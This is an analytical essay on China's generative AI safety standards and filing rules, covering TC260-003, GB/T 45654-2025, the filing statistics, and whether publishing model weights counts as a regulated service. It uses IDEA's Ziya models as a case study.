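In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published TC260-003, a technical document on what a service should achieve before filing. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 succeeded it and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, so an applicant would need a good reason to depart from it.

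The standard lists 31 risks, according to the English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). They range from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to age discrimination, leaked trade secrets and useless medical answers. An appendix of reference methods describes the materials for testing a service:

- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly;
- at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly;
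- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer.

Testers draw at least 1,000 of the 2,000 questions and have people judge the model's answers, then repeat the process with automatic tools. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Developers need to aim slightly above 90% to pass reliably, because a model that gives safe answers exactly 90% of the time would pass one such test only about half the time, while one at 92% would pass about 99% of the time.

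To check refusals, testers draw at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, or 15 out of 300. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

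The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A provider therefore has to meet the 90% requirement by training the model itself to give acceptable answers, not by putting a keyword filter in front of an unsafe model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in its AI industry.

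### Whether publishing weights is a service

The argument against treating published weights as a service starts with Article 2, which covers using generative AI to provide content to the public. Weights generate nothing until someone runs them. A company that downloads them and builds a public chatbot is the one providing content, and it must file if it meets the Article 17 test. The national standard supports this reading because it defines a provider as someone who offers the service through an interactive interface, such as a chat page, or a programmable interface that other software can call.

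For models that run on a phone or other device, the standard also requires the provider to activate the service through official channels, update its keyword library and keep safety logs. An institute that puts weights on a download site has no ongoing connection to the people who use them, so it could not follow these rules. The drafters may not have had such institutes in mind.

However, both definitions are open-ended. Article 22 of the Interim Measures covers services provided through programmable interfaces "and other means", and the definition in the standard ends with "etc." A regulator could argue that a free download, open to everyone in mainland China, is one of those other means. PwC reads the final text as covering only those who serve the public directly, which weakens this argument. But PwC and Duan and colleagues were writing about scope in general and did not discuss published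 weights.

The older deep synthesis provisions give a regulator a stronger argument. Their security assessment requirement covers the supply of "models", and their filing requirement covers technical supporters as well as providers. Many supporters do file. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru counted 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms on the CAC's lists by August 2024, with about one supporter for every three providers. A regulator could therefore demand a security assessment from an institute that published an image generator able to draw realistic faces. The text doesn't settle whether this demand would be valid. The institute could reply that the provisions regulate internet information services, and that uploading a model for anyone to download doesn't amount to supporting any particular service.

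Officials have praised open models without settling whether offering them for download counts as a service that requires filing. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, cited trillion-parameter open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as evidence of progress, according to the news site TMTPost in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Jiang added that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. This praise suggests that the government does not consider each download an unfiled service, but remarks at a press conference are not a legal ruling.

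An institute is more clearly a provider once it adds a web page where anyone can try the model, because that page is an interactive interface. This applies even if the institute charges nothing and calls the page a research demonstration.

### Filed services, labels and a future AI law

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed generative AI service filing and 955 had completed registration, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, the business news outlet Yicai reported in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations grew by 60% and filings by 26%, which suggests that more of the new services now rely on models that someone else has filed. Operators must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The CAC counts services, so the totals don't show how many open-weight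 models the services use.

Since 1 September 2025, separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated content. Providers must add visible or audible labels where the public might be misled, and hidden labels in the file's metadata, which social media platforms then check. These duties apply to the same services as the three earlier regulations, so the status of published weights remains unclear.

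China still has no single national AI law, although the State Council, its cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in 2023. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said that the country would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for AI's whole life cycle, the business magazine Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). That includes development, which the Interim Measures largely do not regulate unless a public service follows. According to Sun and Zeng, an earlier proposal from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, also appears not to be limited to public services. If the final law follows that proposal, institutes that only publish weights could come under regulation for the first time.

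## How the rules affected releases by IDEA and other institutes

The Interim Measures probably left IDEA free to publish Ziya's weights. The rule that most directly affected Ziya came six months later and limited how others could use models like it. A clause in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) required providers that built their services on a third party's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. The main Ziya models were built on LLaMA, whose developer, Meta, had no service to file because it ran no chatbot in mainland China.

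### The filed-model clause

TC260-003 was a technical document without legal force. *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, an article in the Geopolitechs newsletter, said it still mattered because it was the only detailed official standard for the security assessments that the Interim Measures require. The article said developers could still use unfiled models for research and development. It warned that strict enforcement would hurt the many Chinese startups then using Llama 2, and suggested the government might want a "sovereign" Chinese model instead of dependence on American ones.

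Few filed models were available. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reported that the CAC had filed 64 generative AI services by December 2023. The CAC also files services, not weights. An institute that only publishes weights has nothing to file, so its model would stay unfiled until somebody launched a public service with it. On this reading, the clause could have made an institute's models less useful to businesses without regulating the institute.

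The TC260 document also gives no threshold for when an adapted model stops counting as a third party's. Ziya2 fits the document's definition of a foundation model, and IDEA had trained it on 700 billion tokens, about a third as many as Meta had used for LLaMA 2. IDEA could have argued that Ziya2 was its own foundation model, but a regulator could have answered that it was still an adapted version of LLaMA 2.

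The clause disappeared from the draft national standard of May 2024, twelve weeks after TC260-003 was published. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, called this a clear policy shift and attributed it to objections from China's AI industry and many experts. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from one observer. The shortage of filed models and the fact that regulators test the finished service anyway may also have contributed. Geopolitechs added that providers were now free to build on Llama 3, which was premature because a draft for comment did not itself change the rules.

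The final text, GB/T 45654-2025, doesn't contain the clause in its model requirements or appendices either. It requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It also recommends that a service with an interactive interface disclose which foundation model it uses, but CSET's translation shows that assessors treat this as optional.

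Filed models keep one advantage, because Guangzhou's guide offers the lighter registration procedure only to services that directly call a filed model. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 had completed registration, according to MLex (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records nearly as many registrations (46) as new filings (48) in January and February 2026.

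Institutions also still track whether models are filed. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, records whether the base model is Chinese or foreign, whether it is filed, and its filing number. The form doesn't bar unfiled models.

### Four uses of Ziya, judged over time

Suppose an organisation in Shenzhen has a copy of Ziya. It could post the weights online, use the model internally, open a public chatbot, or sell access through a public API, an interface that other people's software can call. The table leaves out Meta's licence and treats the chatbot and the API as capable of influencing public opinion, which is the test for whether filing is required.

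| Act | January to August 2023 | 15 August 2023 to February 2024 | Under TC260-003, from 29 February 2024 | Since 1 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the weights | No clear duty to file | Probably not a service | Probably not a service, so the clause doesn't apply | Probably not a service |
| Use it internally | No filing | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Open a public chatbot | Algorithm filing and security assessment | The same, plus the duties in the Interim Measures | The same, and the base model must be filed | Full filing, with no condition on the base model |
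| Offer a public API | Algorithm filing, at least as a technical supporter | Same as a chatbot | Same as a chatbot | Same as a chatbot |

The first column has entries because the deep synthesis provisions had been in force since 10 January 2023. In June the CAC published a list of 41 companies with deep synthesis algorithms, some of them Alibaba affiliates, as TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) reported. Xie and Zhao's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, reports that a leading app store operator cited the same provisions when it removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT on 31 July, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. A company that put Ziya v1 in a public app that summer therefore already faced regulation before the Interim Measures applied.

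The uncertainty about weights comes mostly from these older provisions. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) confirms that technical supporters must still file under them. An API operator fairly clearly counts as a technical supporter, but it is less clear whether someone who only uploads a file does.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts internal use of generative AI. Duan and colleagues noted that this relieved companies that wanted to use it to make their staff more efficient.

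Meta's licence restricted Ziya v1 more than the regulations did. IDEA could post only delta weights, and companies could not use the model in their business, even internally, or offer it as a commercial chatbot or API. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources, so a company that ran Ziya v1 commercially in breach of Meta's terms would also have struggled to show that it complied with the regulations.

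Ziya2 mostly avoided the licence barrier because LLaMA 2's terms let IDEA publish full weights and let most businesses use them in all four ways. The remaining barriers were the filing process and, from 29 February 2024, the clause on filed models. A company that adopted Ziya2 on its release in November 2023 had at most four months before TC260-003 appeared. Approval typically takes two to five months, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 filings. Few companies could therefore have built a product on Ziya2 and had it approved in time.

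It is unclear how strictly officials applied the clause. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 971 self-described "large models" in the CAC's lists up to April 2025 and guessed that most were lightly adapted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama. If some were built on Llama and entered the lists after February 2024, officials were allowing exceptions. But the guess was about the entries as a group and does not show that any particular one was built on Llama.

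### What the data rules would ask of a model trained on WuDao

TC260-003 and the national standard both set rules for training data, but they apply to service providers, so IDEA didn't have to meet them just to publish weights. A company that wanted to run one of IDEA's generative models as a public service would have to meet them, and the WuDao Corpora would be the first problem.

The provider samples each source before collecting from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the provider samples again and applies the same limit. Under the national standard, an open dataset counts as a source, just as a single website does. All of WuDao could therefore pass or fail as a unit, even though BAAI had assembled it from many places.

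The phrase "illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. Most of the text in any large web collection belongs to someone. If a regulator treated unlicensed copying for training as infringement, more than 5% of such a collection could easily count as "illegal and unhealthy".

Data from a source that passes must still be filtered. In the standard's reference method, assessors read at least 4,000 items from the filtered data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also run automatic checks on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. For the 180-gigabyte version of WuDao that IDEA used for most of its early models, the sample would be at least 18 gigabytes.

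TC260-003 required a provider to hold an open-source licence or similar document for each open dataset. The national standard requires the provider to comply with the licence or obtain separate authorisation, and assessors check at least a tenth of the datasets. A provider using WuDao would have to produce BAAI's terms and show that they permitted its use of the data. A commercial service would fail this check if the terms covered only research.

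Providers also need several sources for each language. A Chinese model trained on WuDao alone would not meet this requirement. Ziya probably would, because IDEA had added text that it collected itself, although a provider would need the collection records. The Erlangshen models classify and analyse text instead of generating it, so a service built on them would not normally be a generative AI service subject to this requirement.

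A companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652, calls for more detailed records, at least in the April 2024 draft that CSET translated. Providers would label each sample with the name of its dataset and source organisation, such as WuDao and BAAI. For text written by another AI system, they would record the system's version and when it produced the text. Other AI systems wrote about two million of Ziya's fine-tuning examples, so a provider would have to reconstruct the versions and dates from other people's documentation.

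The base model's training data is harder to document. IDEA could describe the text it had added to LLaMA, but it could not supply Meta's records of LLaMA's original training data. Both documents define training data as everything that serves directly as input for model training, and neither specifies whether this includes data another company used to train the base model years earlier. The filed-model clause had addressed this indirectly, because officials would already have reviewed the base model's data when its developer filed. Now that the clause is gone, a provider that builds on a foreign model may be unable to account for that model's training data if officials ask.

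### Who filed, and who wrote the standards

By April 2025, the CAC's lists included 66 entries for Alibaba and its affiliate Ant and 14 for Zhipu, according to Trivium China's count, which combines algorithm and generative AI service filings. Alibaba and Zhipu were both on the CAC's first consolidated list of 117 generative AI services, according to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, an article by AppInChina, which sells market-entry services. Qian found that Zhipu, whose newer name is Z.ai, filed nearly a year before most other startups.

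These numbers are a poor measure of technical strength. DeepSeek had three entries. Alibaba's total includes a dance-video generator and a helper bot for restaurants. Each model family usually gets one entry, however many versions follow.

Research organisations also file models. Qian names Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated institute, among those developing general-purpose models, and Tongji University's engineers filed a model called CivilGPT for their own discipline. Academic and public institutes can therefore complete the process, but it is not established whether IDEA or BAAI has done so. Trivium China's ranking covers only 20 large technology companies, so the absence of both institutes from it does not show whether they have filed. An entry for IDEA might appear under its full Chinese name, 粤港澳大湾区数字经济研究院, or under the name of a spin-off.

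Filing can also bring in money for an institute that wants to run a public service. According to Qian, dozens of cities in five leading provinces, including Guangdong, offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. The smallest reward, about $71,500, is more than the estimated $61,000 in computing time for Ziya's continued pre-training. It isn't clear that IDEA could have claimed such a reward in 2023, and the reward doesn't cover the staff time that filing takes.

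The companies that filed early also helped write the requirements. Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory are among the 35 organisations that drafted TC260-003, but IDEA and BAAI are not. Alibaba Cloud and Tsinghua also helped draft the national standard, as did DeepSeek and 01.AI, but Zhipu, IDEA and BAAI did not.

The list of drafters for TC260-003 doesn't show who proposed the ban on using unfiled foundation models. Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu were among the drafters and may have supported it out of self-interest, since they had foundation models of their own and the ban would have pushed smaller companies towards them. But the drafters also included a research institute of the police ministry and China's national computer emergency response centre, either of which might have wanted the ban for security reasons. Alibaba Cloud also helped to draft the standard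 that left the ban out.

### Did regulation change IDEA's course?

IDEA's releases did not slow after the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, which suggests that the rules did not deter it from publishing. Over the next five and a half months it released two programming models, Ziya2, a Taiyi image generator and, with its university partner, SUS-Chat. The image generator is especially strong evidence because it was the kind of model most exposed to the deep synthesis provisions.

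Other developers' behaviour supports the same conclusion, since they were loosening their terms as the rules arrived. In July 2023, the month the CAC published the final Measures, Tsinghua and Zhipu opened their ChatGLM models to free commercial use after registration. Alibaba released Qwen-7B in early August.

TC260-003 fits the dates better. IDEA's language-model work seems to have stopped around the time the document appeared, and the last known Fengshenbang release came a month before it. Geopolitechs described the final text as clarifying the requirement, so a version of the clause may already have been circulating by October 2023, when TC260 published a draft. In December, IDEA and its partner built SUS-Chat on Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, instead of on a Meta model, as an institute that expected trouble over foreign base models might have done.

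IDEA might also have chosen Yi-34B for its quality. SUS-Chat came second on an international leaderboard within days, which is enough to explain the choice. The switch also weakens the case that the clause ended the project, since it shows that IDEA could move to a Chinese base model when it wanted to. The clause was gone from the next draft by May 2024, but no new Ziya model followed. By then, some of the people who would have built one may have left.

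The other explanations need less guesswork. Training Ziya2 took at least 92,000 processor-hours, three times as many as the first Ziya's continued pre-training. At the same assumed rental price, that would cost about $184,000. The resulting model was roughly level with Baichuan2 in Chinese, and businesses could already choose among several free Chinese models from better-funded developers. Two of the project's leaders went into robotics. Any of these factors could have ended an open-model project even without AI rules.

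Regulation is therefore the weakest of the proposed causes for IDEA's retreat from language models, though the evidence doesn't exclude it. A compliance statement from IDEA or a rejected filing for a Ziya chatbot would change that judgement. The rules better explain why a business in 2024 might have passed over Ziya2 for a model like Qwen, whose developer had been filing its services from the start.

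IDEA's later work on computer vision is also less likely to fall under these rules. A system that finds objects in a picture mainly returns boxes and labels, and it is doubtful whether that counts as generating content. IDEA could therefore offer such a system through a public API with less regulatory risk than a chatbot. The lower risk may have been a benefit of the move into vision, but there is no evidence that it was the motive.
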